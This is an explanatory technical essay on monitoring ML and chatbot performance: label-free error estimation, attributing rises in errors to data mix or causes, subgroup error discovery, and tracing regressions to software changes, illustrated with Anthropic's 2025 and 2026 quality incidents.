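Suppose a model errs on 10% of its labelled cases, and 10% of its confidence scores on those cases are below 0.62. The method then uses 0.62 as the threshold. If 17% of the scores in production are below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 17%. The method assumes that the number of cases below the threshold still matches the number of errors, but those cases need not be the ones the model got wrong.

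Suppose the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, so that 15% of predictions go from right to wrong. If the estimate of 17% was accurate before the change, the true error rate is now 32%. The model computes its confidence from the input alone, so the scores don't change, and the estimate, which is the share of scores below 0.62, stays at 17%. Importance weighting and averaged confidence would fail in the same way, because neither uses information about the new answers.

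Garg and colleagues proved that their method works for a simple artificial problem in which one feature determines the answer and another is only correlated with it. The estimate stays correct when that correlation strengthens or weakens, but the method overestimates accuracy if the range of the first feature shrinks.

### Sparse joint shift

In practice the inputs and the frequency of each answer can change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow for this as long as only a few features are involved. Let I be that small set of features. Under *sparse joint shift*, the other features keep the same distribution among cases that share the same answer and the same values of the features in I:

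P_now(x_rest | x_I, y) = P_old(x_rest | x_I, y).

For features with a limited number of values, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a candidate set I, such as age group alone.
2. Find weights w(x_I, y) that make the old data resemble the current inputs as closely as possible, so that Σ_y w(x_I, y)P_old(x, y) is close to P_now(x).
3. Repeat this for the other candidate sets and keep the one that gives the closest match.
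4. Multiply each old error by its weight and take the average.

The other features have to differ enough between answers to reveal how common each answer has become. This method will also miss a shift that changes P(y|X) but leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou tried the method on a model that predicts whether a person will test positive for COVID-19. They simulated a new variant by raising the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points, and their method estimated 16.7. A method that assumes label shift gave 26.3, and one that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6. The simulation satisfied the assumption of sparse joint shift exactly, which favours their method.

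They also tested the method on real differences between US states and between years, using census data. For models that predict employment, its typical error was about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for both alternatives. For models that predict insurance coverage, only one version of the method did better than the label-shift method, with an error of 1.7 points compared with 2.1. The other version had an error of 2.2.

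### How accurate the estimates are

Białek and colleagues ran the largest of the recent comparisons. They trained five kinds of model on US census data from 2015, set up the estimators with labelled data from 2016, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 cases. This gave 36,557 batches across 959 combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the average error of each estimate in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation between batches of that size:

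| Method | Error in estimated accuracy | Error in estimated F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Averaged calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Even if a model's performance never changed, assuming no change would score about 0.8 standard errors because of chance variation. The best methods come close to that level. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so PAPE's advantage over assuming no change is roughly 0.6 points. The advantage was larger when performance had changed a lot. Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

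Average thresholded confidence did poorly here but very well in Garg and colleagues' own tests, which were mostly on images. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaged confidence. The most likely explanation is that image classifiers are often badly calibrated on unfamiliar data, which harms averaged confidence most. When Kivimäki and colleagues simulated scores that were calibrated by construction, averaged confidence tracked the true accuracy, while the threshold method increasingly underestimated it as the data shifted. They conclude that the best method depends heavily on the case.

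All the methods did worse on new kinds of object within familiar categories. On four such image collections, Garg and colleagues' method was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, and averaging confidence was off by 21.6 to 29.9.

The newest comparison, by Leest and colleagues, adds simulated data faults to real datasets whose populations also change. Their method copies each known fault onto the old labelled data, for instance by deleting the same share of customers' ages, and then applies importance weights based on unaffected features. When data went missing from the streaming service's records, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points when assuming no change, 4.9 with importance weighting, and 3.0 with the combined method. But when data went missing from loan records, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1. The researchers also specified which faults had occurred when running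 their method, and an engineer would not always know this.

In a twelve-week illustration with the streaming service, labels took 37 days to arrive. The combined method was more accurate on average than importance weighting, but it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause.

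### Why free-text answers are harder

These tests used models that choose from a fixed set of answers or predict a number. A chatbot can express the same answer in many ways, and the probability it assigns to a sentence depends partly on the wording. "You have 60 days" and "You have two months" may get different probabilities even though they give the same answer.

*Confidence* has several competing meanings for language models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods based on the level of certainty a model outputs when prompted, its token probabilities, agreement between its repeated answers, and its internal signals.

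*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several confidence scores on datasets not used to train them. On 1,502 biomedical questions, a score trained for the purpose distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Token probability reached 0.68, an LLM judge 0.65, and the model's own rating of its answer 0.59. Even a score with a high AUROC must be calibrated for the questions being asked before it can be used to estimate an error rate. The share of correct answers ranged from 50% to 82% across six datasets in the study, so a calibration from one could be badly wrong for another.

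Another problem with stated confidence is that models keep giving the same few numbers. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), about 30% of the confidence scores were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. This can make the threshold method unusable. If 5% of the scores are below 0.80 and another 30% are exactly 0.80, a threshold can put 5% or 35% of the cases below it, but not the 10% needed to match a 10% error rate.

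### Agreement between samples or models

Developers can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If the most common answer appears in 45 of 50 samples, the agreement is 90%. For free text, software must first group answers that mean the same thing. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. For example, "You can return it within 60 days" matches "You have 60 days to return it" but not "You have 60 days if it is unopened".

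Drawing 50 samples for every question takes a lot of compute. The same paper describes a method that draws one extra answer per question and records only whether it agrees with the original. A single yes or no is noisy, but averaging over many questions with similar confidence scores shows how much agreement to expect at each score. The result is calibrated to agreement, so it gives the probability of being right only to the extent that agreement and correctness coincide.

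They can differ widely. A chatbot that reads the same outdated policy page every time may promise "60 days" in all 50 samples.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness, using 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from a mathematics competition. Agreement correlated with correctness, but only at 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers agreed less often, and 36% of its confident answers were wrong.

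GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on newer models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 science questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. These rates come from unusually hard questions and will not apply to questions about refunds. Ding also did not test open-ended text, where mistakes in matching answers by meaning would be another source of error.

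Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions. A developer can run a similar check by rewording a question or reordering the retrieved documents before asking again.

Using two different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Garg and colleagues tested estimating the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models disagree. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer to 6% of questions and disagree on another 4%, where each is right half the time. The estimate would be 4%, although each model is wrong 8% of the time. On Amazon reviews, the disagreement method was off by 17.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for average thresholded confidence.

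Models from different companies still share mistakes. In Ding's comparison on 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on the same 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model chooses each option. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the official answers. For image classifiers, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) measures the classifier's agreement with a reference that combines its predictions with those of a large outside model. This should reduce the influence of the classifier's own biases, but errors common to both models would remain.

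### When an estimate should lead to labelling

An estimate without labels is most useful as an alarm. To choose the alarm's threshold, the developer can wait for labels from past periods, then compare the measured error rates with what the method would have estimated at the time. If nearly all the past estimates were within two percentage points of the truth, a rise in the estimated error rate from 10% to 17% is a good reason to start labelling, but a rise from 10% to 11% is not. A random sample of 500 labelled inputs would then measure a true error rate of 17% to within about 3.3 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 10%. Inputs unlike anything in the old data are worth labelling whatever the estimate, because the old labels provide little evidence about the error rate on them.

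The estimated error rate can stay steady even when the correct answers have changed. The developer should therefore keep labelling a small random sample while the estimate is steady, and check more cases after any known change in the rules, such as the shop's new refund period.

The estimate may be too coarse even as an alarm for a system that is usually right. If the shop's chatbot errs on 2% of answers, the shop cannot use an estimate that is typically off by two points to tell a doubling of errors from no change. The shop also cannot use its existing threshold to judge a replacement model, because a new model may give the same answers with different confidence. To set a new threshold, the shop would need labelled answers from the new model, and it could already use those labels to measure the error rate directly.

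## Explaining a rise in errors by changes in the data

When new labels confirm that a system's error rate has risen, the developer has to find out why. Customers may be asking the shop's chatbot more of the questions it has always handled badly, in which case the shop can work on improving those answers. Or the chatbot may have become worse at familiar questions, so something other than the mix of questions has changed.

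### A changed mix or changed error rates

Suppose the shop sorts its conversations into group A, questions about the customer's own purchases, and group B, questions about gifts. It then labels a random sample from November and another from January:

| | Share in November | Error rate in November | Share in January | Error rate in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own purchases | 80% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
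| B: gifts | 20% | 20% | 50% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 100% | 15% |

The overall error rate is the sum of each group's share times its error rate, so it rose by 7 percentage points, from 8% to 15%. To divide the rise between the mix and the error rates, the shop can calculate the overall rate with only one of them changed. With November's mix and January's error rates, it would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12.5%. On this calculation the mix accounts for 4.5 points and the error rates for the other 2.5. But if the shop changes the error rates first, it gets 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 24%, or 9.6%, so the error rates account for only 1.6 points and the mix for 5.4.

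The answers differ by 0.9 points because the two changes reinforced each other: the extra gift questions arrived just as the chatbot got worse at gift questions. Neither order is more correct. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it, takes the average over all orders. It assigns 4.95 points to the mix and 2.05 to the error rates. If w is a group's share, r its error rate, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods, then

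mix = Σ (w₁ − w₀)(r₀ + r₁)/2 and rates = Σ (r₁ − r₀)(w₀ + w₁)/2.

The formula for the rates also gives a figure for each group, here 0.65 points for A and 1.40 for B. Economists have used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, since 1973 to explain differences between groups.

These figures are less exact than they look. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that many attribution methods give no confidence intervals. If the shop counts all its conversations but has only 500 labels from each period, the change in the mix accounts for 4.95 points (±1.5, approximately) and the change in the rates accounts for 2.05 (±4.1, approximately). The shop could be confident that the additional gift questions raised its error rate, but not that the chatbot had become worse at anything.

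The division also depends on how finely the shop sorts its conversations. Perhaps the chatbot has always failed on 10% of gift questions from people with a receipt and 30% of those from people without one. If the share from people without a receipt rose from 50% to 70%, the error rate on gift questions would rise from 20% to 24% even though the chatbot had not become worse. Sorting by receipt would move 1.40 points from the rates to the mix.

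### Many features and causal graphs

With dozens of features there are too many groups for a table. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a general form of the same calculation. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the earlier and later error rates for cases with features x, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the earlier and later cases. The rise is then

(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

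The part in brackets is the effect of the mix, and the rest is the effect of the error rates. For the shop, this formula would attribute 4.5 points to the mix and 2.5 to the error rates, because it changes the mix first. To use the formula, the developer needs labels from both periods and enough earlier cases of every kind that now occurs.

To divide the rise among n separate factors, the developer can again use the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the change in the error rate when only the factors in the set S have moved to their later state. Factor i then receives

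φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that leaves out i. This takes 2ⁿ values of v, or more than a million for 20 factors, so software usually works with a sample of the possible orders.

The factors must be able to change separately, but features often change together. If a hospital's patients become older, for example, their average blood pressure rises too. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this with a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each factor is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. An older population changes the distribution of age but not the distribution of blood pressure at a given age, so the method attributes the whole change in errors to age.

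The method depends on three assumptions. First, the graph must be correct and the data must include all its variables. Second, the mechanisms in the graph must change independently of one another. Third, every kind of case in the later data must also occur in the earlier data, because the method estimates v(S) by importance weighting.

Data alone are not always enough to determine the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts y from x. In one version of the example, y causes x, as an infection causes a fever, and y becomes more common or severe. In the other, x causes y, as smoking causes lung disease, and x changes. The model's performance changes by exactly the same amount in both versions, but the correct explanation is the change in y in the first and the change in x in the second.

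They also tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and applied to 250 patients in the South. To plant a known cause, they removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was worse in the South by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this drop in performance to age. Training on additional older patients reduced the drop by 36.6%. The method detected the planted cause, but age's true share is unknown, and extra training data can reduce errors whatever their cause.

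In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. When they tested the model against a different annotator's outlines, differences in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4%, with a spread of ±8.9, and differences in the scans for 1.6% (±7.1). At a different imaging centre, the scans accounted for 6.5% (±9.1) and annotation for 2.6% (±5.8). The expected cause accounted for the larger average loss in both tests, but the spreads are so wide that a single result could easily implicate the wrong cause. The annotator experiment also shows that an apparent rise in errors can come from a change in who supplies the ground truth.

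### Attribution without current labels

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, argue that developers cannot in practice obtain the complete causal knowledge that such graphs require. Their alternative, *Explanatory Performance Estimation* (XPE), needs neither a graph nor current labels. It has four steps:

1. Match current inputs to old labelled ones by *optimal transport*, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance.
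2. Assume that each current input has the same correct answer as its old partner.
3. Replace some features of the current input with its partner's values, run the model, and record how the loss, a measure of error, changes.
4. Repeat this for other sets of features and calculate each feature's Shapley value.

The method suits faults such as dirt on a camera lens, which changes how a picture of a 4 looks but not its correct label. If the matching is right, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the correct answers differ by at most ε between matched examples, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε. But when the shop shortens its refund period, some answers that were right become wrong. For those questions ε is 1, so the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the estimate can't be off by more than 1 anyway.

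Decker and colleagues tested XPE on nine datasets. They added eight kinds of simulated fault, such as fog and spatter, to four image collections, then checked whether restoring the features XPE picked reduced the model's loss. The correlation between attribution and this reduction ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for XPE, and never exceeded 0.32 for two simpler methods. One of the simpler methods picks features that have drifted and that the model relies on, as many engineers would. This can pick the wrong features, because a model can rely on a feature and still cope with a change in it.

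XPE also gave sensible results for a speech recogniser trained only on men's voices. As the share of women in the test data rose, XPE assigned more of the effect to the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices. It did much worse on tabular data. When a quarter of the values in one column were missing, the correlation between XPE's attributions and the true effect ranged from 0.03 to 0.43 across four datasets and two kinds of model, and seven of the eight correlations were 0.12 or lower. The simpler methods did even worse, but XPE's attributions were still a poor guide to what needed repair.

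Two other methods work without current labels. The sparse joint shift method of Chen and colleagues identifies the few features whose change would account for the new inputs, but if more than half of the features may have shifted, several explanations can fit equally well. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains changes in a model's predictions, such as a rise in a bank's loan approvals, by changes in proportions within groups, such as the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. The method also reports how much of the change remains unexplained. For a breast cancer model made of 100 decision trees, this was between 0.4% and 31.2%, depending on which tree supplied the groups. Even a complete explanation of a change in predictions would not show whether errors had risen, since a bank may approve more loans because more applicants can repay them.

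### Separating population changes from data faults

Matching inputs as XPE does can fail badly when the population itself changes. Leest and colleagues tested this kind of matching on the music streaming service's model for predicting which subscribers will leave. After the failed join that set some users' activity to zero, the estimated F1 score was off by only 0.05. When users really did become less active, it was off by 0.41, because the matching treated newly inactive users as if they were still as likely to stay as active ones. Simply assuming that performance had not changed gave an error of 0.12. Importance weighting has the opposite problem, described in the previous section.

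In *counterfactual model testing*, the combined method introduced earlier, Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on old labelled data. The pipeline's own records, such as a flag on each failed join or the age of each activity summary, show which faults occurred and how often. Repeating the test with one fault removed gives the *repair gain*:

repair gain = performance without that fault − performance with all the faults.

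The researchers tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and three datasets that follow events over time. For missing data at the streaming service, the estimated gain in accuracy from repairs was off by 0.87 percentage points on average. Ignoring the change in population raised that error to 1.55 points, and assuming that repairs would achieve nothing raised it to 2.35. Accounting for the change in population improved the estimated gain for every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

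The twelve-week illustration at the streaming service, which had five planted faults, shows why the repair gain is more useful than a fault's size. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. A wrong table of payment methods did more damage. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the most valuable repair, but a test that ignored the change in population estimated its gain as slightly below zero. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the subscribers who left.

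The method's estimates were less accurate when four simulated faults happened together and it accounted for only some of them. The researchers did not test what happens if engineers identify the wrong fault.

### Searching for the subgroups where errors concentrate

The shop chose its two groups in advance. When a developer does not know which groups to check, software can search for an *error slice*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines this as a group whose error rate exceeds the overall rate by more than a chosen margin and whose members have as much in common as possible. For tabular data, the software tries combinations of features. For text or images, it can cluster similar cases that the model gets wrong, and a person must then work out what the cases in each cluster share.

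A search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. If the shop tests 200 properties that have nothing to do with errors, each at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false findings. The simplest protection is to search one part of the data and test the findings on another, as *SubROC* (2025) does, with a correction for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which is so strict that it misses many real patterns. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share, and reports the first k findings.

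Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use decoys instead. Their procedure, JANUS, makes each decoy by taking a yes-or-no property of the test cases, such as "the question is long", and shuffling its values at random among the cases. Any link between a decoy and the errors is therefore a coincidence. If 5 of 100 decoys exceed some threshold, about 2 of 40 real properties should do so by chance. If 8 real properties exceed it, roughly a quarter of those are probably coincidences too. JANUS selects a threshold that keeps this estimated share at or below 10%. It then checks the surviving properties on held-out cases, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten points.

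In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five reflected a difficulty that the researchers had built in, which was that some questions required a long chain of lookups. The model failed on 65% of those questions and 7.5% of the others. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with about 1.5% for Benjamini-Hochberg with the same held-out check.

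Missed patterns are a bigger problem. In simulations with the researchers' sample sizes of 115 to 160 cases, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It needed a difference of at least 36 points to find a pattern in 80% of simulations. Finding no bad subgroup in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that errors are evenly spread.

People can also misread a slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector fails. The participants were right more often with groups from two search algorithms than with random errors. But a description that fitted more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns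 that models often do no worse than usual on the complete group that a slice suggests. If a slice seems to show stop signs in snow, the developer should therefore collect new photographs of such signs and measure the error rate on those.

### Why an explanation may not be a cause

When two features of the data are correlated, errors caused by one can seem to come from the other. If most gift questions reach the shop through its mobile app, comparing the app with the website will give much the same figures as comparing gifts with customers' own purchases, and the shop might wrongly blame the app. To find out which is responsible, it could compare gift questions from the website with other questions from the app, if it has enough of both. Otherwise, it can replay recorded conversations and change either the subject or the app's settings while keeping the other fixed.

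Singh and colleagues' method makes this ambiguity explicit. It first tests whether errors have risen by more than a tolerated amount in any sizeable subgroup, then flags every candidate explanation that the data do not rule out. A small dataset rules out few explanations, so a long list of flagged features may only mean that the developer has too few labels. The researchers leave the final choice to a human expert.

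A decomposition cannot separately identify the effect of a change that nobody recorded. No feature of a customer's message shows that the shop shortened its refund period on 1 January, so the effect would appear as higher error rates within the groups. A faulty software release could produce the same result. The part of a rise that a decomposition assigns to error rates is whatever the recorded features don't explain, and it can have several causes at once.

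The explanation also depends on the baseline. Last January, half of the shop's questions may also have been about gifts, with error rates of 5% and 22% and an overall rate of 13.5%. Errors would then have risen by only 1.5 points since that month, and the mix would account for none of the rise. The November comparison helps explain why this month is worse than an ordinary one, while the January comparison shows what is new this year. The shop should choose the baseline that fits its question before it looks at the results.

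### What knowledge of the data pipeline adds

Records from outside the model can separate explanations that the model's data cannot. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, give the example of a website whose logs show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A model that predicts which customers will leave uses those visits as an input:

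| Possible explanation | Where to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign brought in more older shoppers | Campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale changed younger users' behaviour | Market news | Retrain the model |
| A change in the data format and out-of-date features corrupted the input | Pipeline error logs, time of each feature's last update | Repair the pipeline |

Singh and colleagues found a real fault by combining statistics with a review of data extraction procedures. A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital was 6.1 percentage points less accurate at a second hospital than at the one that supplied its training data. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients, the change in patient mix lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. The number of emergency department visits best explained both the change in mix and the change in outcomes.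 The researchers suspected that the hospitals defined this feature differently, because a change of definition can affect both. The statistics alone could not confirm this, so they checked how each hospital extracted its data and found that the definitions did differ. After they corrected the feature, the change in mix no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

These checks work only if someone has written the information down. According to the 2025 review, engineers often keep what they know about a pipeline in chat threads and personal notes. The shop would do better to keep one dated list of promotions, policy changes and pipeline repairs, so that an investigator could compare those dates with the date when errors began to rise.

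## Tracing a rise in errors to a change in the software

The shop's dated list of events should also include changes to its software: new harness versions, prompt edits, model changes, new server settings, and experiments that only some customers see. If the chatbot starts making more errors on familiar questions, an investigator can use this *change log* to find what changed around that time, then test whether any of those changes caused the errors.

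### From a date to a cause

| Step | What a clear result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Match the onset to the change log | Changes made after the onset did not start the errors | Any earlier change could be responsible |
| Compare affected and unaffected traffic | The cause involves something that differs between the two groups | Which difference matters, if there are several |
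| Replay requests on the old and new versions | The new version produces the errors even when the requests are the same | Which change within the version is responsible |
| Bisect the changes | The errors begin at one particular change | Whether that change is faulty or exposed an older fault |
| Ablate one element | The element contributes to the errors in the current set-up | Whether it would do so in a different set-up |
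| Roll back | Undoing the change reduces errors in real use | Which part of the change mattered |

To match the rise to a change by date, the investigator has to estimate when the error rate rose. In the sequential test described earlier, the most likely starting point is the answer from which a score restarted at zero would have grown largest. For a rise from 2% to 6%, this estimate can easily be off by a hundred labelled answers, which is two days at 50 labels a day. If the company makes ten changes a day, a margin of two days in either direction leaves about 40 changes that could have caused the rise.

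Comparing error rates between groups of requests can shorten the list of possible causes. Suppose reviewers find 12 wrong answers among 200 from server 3, and 18 among 1,800 from the other nine servers. If the server made no difference, server 3 would account for about 3 of the 30 errors. This comparison is convincing if software assigns requests to servers at random. A similar gap between the shop's app and its website could come from differences between their customers.

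Replay avoids that problem because both versions answer the same recorded requests. The shop still has to compare error rates over repeated runs, and the trace has to include whatever condition triggers the fault.

*Bisection* finds the change at which errors begin by repeatedly halving the list of changes. With 64 changes between a good version and a bad one, this takes six tests. The investigator first tests the version after the 32nd change, then continues in whichever half contains the switch from good to bad. For a chatbot, each test needs many runs. Suppose good versions get 5% of refund questions wrong and bad versions 40%. If the investigator asks 20 questions and calls a version bad when at least four answers are wrong, each verdict has about a 1.6% chance of being mistaken. Over six tests, the chance of at least one mistake is about 9%, so the versions just before and after the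 suspected change are worth retesting. Bisection also assumes that a single change broke the system and that it stayed broken.

Ablation suits elements with no natural order, such as the lines of a prompt. But it can miss a cause when another element has the same effect. If two lines each make the chatbot too brief, removing only one may change nothing.

Teams usually roll back software to fix a problem, as in many of Microsoft's incidents, but a rollback can also test whether the new version caused the errors. If the shop returns every customer to the old version and errors fall, the reason might be that customers asked easier questions that week. Returning a random half of conversations to the old version rules this out, but it leaves the other half exposed to the fault, so it suits only minor errors.

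### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model's file never changed, that every server ran exactly the same software, and that he saw nowhere that drift could happen (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Claude's answers did get worse in August 2025, and the causes were all in the software and settings around the model.

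Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes. They run on three kinds of hardware, including TPUs, which are Google's AI chips.

| | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Cause | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Wrong configuration on TPU servers | New code exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, which translates programs for the chip |
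| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Symptom | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates |
| Remedy | Corrected routing from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

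Engineers who use a change log to trace a rise in errors can mistake a change that worsened an existing fault for the original cause. The misrouting fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to *load balancing*, the distribution of requests among servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Undoing that change would probably have returned the share to about 0.8% without fixing the original fault.

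The errors affected some users much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. If 1,000 users send 50 messages each and 0.8% of messages are misrouted independently, about 330 users get a bad answer, usually just one. If all of a user's messages instead go to the same server as the first, about eight users get 50 bad answers each. The real pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the period had at least one misrouted message.

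The token-selection fault had an older origin. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The cause seemed to be that operations running at different numerical precision gave different results for which token was most probable. On 26 August 2025 the engineers released code that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A bisection would have ended at the August release, although the faulty operation was already in the earlier code.

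This bug was hard to reproduce because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The clearest evidence was a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled that model back as a precaution, so it is unproved that the bug caused errors there.

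Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and it released changes to a small group first. The tests were too noisy to reveal the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Users' reports of specific symptoms helped to tell the faults apart, although Anthropic does not explain step by step how it found the misrouting.

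In *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, Anthropic announced two resolved bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began. The bug that corrupted output was not one of them, and Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn criticises the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. Hearn's criticism is fair for token selection, but a unit test would probably not have caught requests going to the wrong servers.

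### Three product changes at Anthropic in 2026

The next spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. Anthropic had quickly confirmed that the model interface it sells to other developers and the software that runs the models were unaffected, so investigators looked for the cause in the product.

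Claude Code has a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium" on 4 March. Based on its tests, Anthropic expected a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits. Users soon reported worse results, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic had announced the change in the product, so the cause was not hidden. The company had misjudged how much users would mind, and it reversed the change on 7 April after they complained.

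**Deleted reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. After an hour without activity, the server's cache of processed text has expired, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of text to process. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, which would explain separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too quickly.

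The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, run only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A trace of the text that reached the model would have shown that reasoning was missing, but only in a session where the bug was active.

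Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, so the result does not show how useful the reviewer would have been beforehand.

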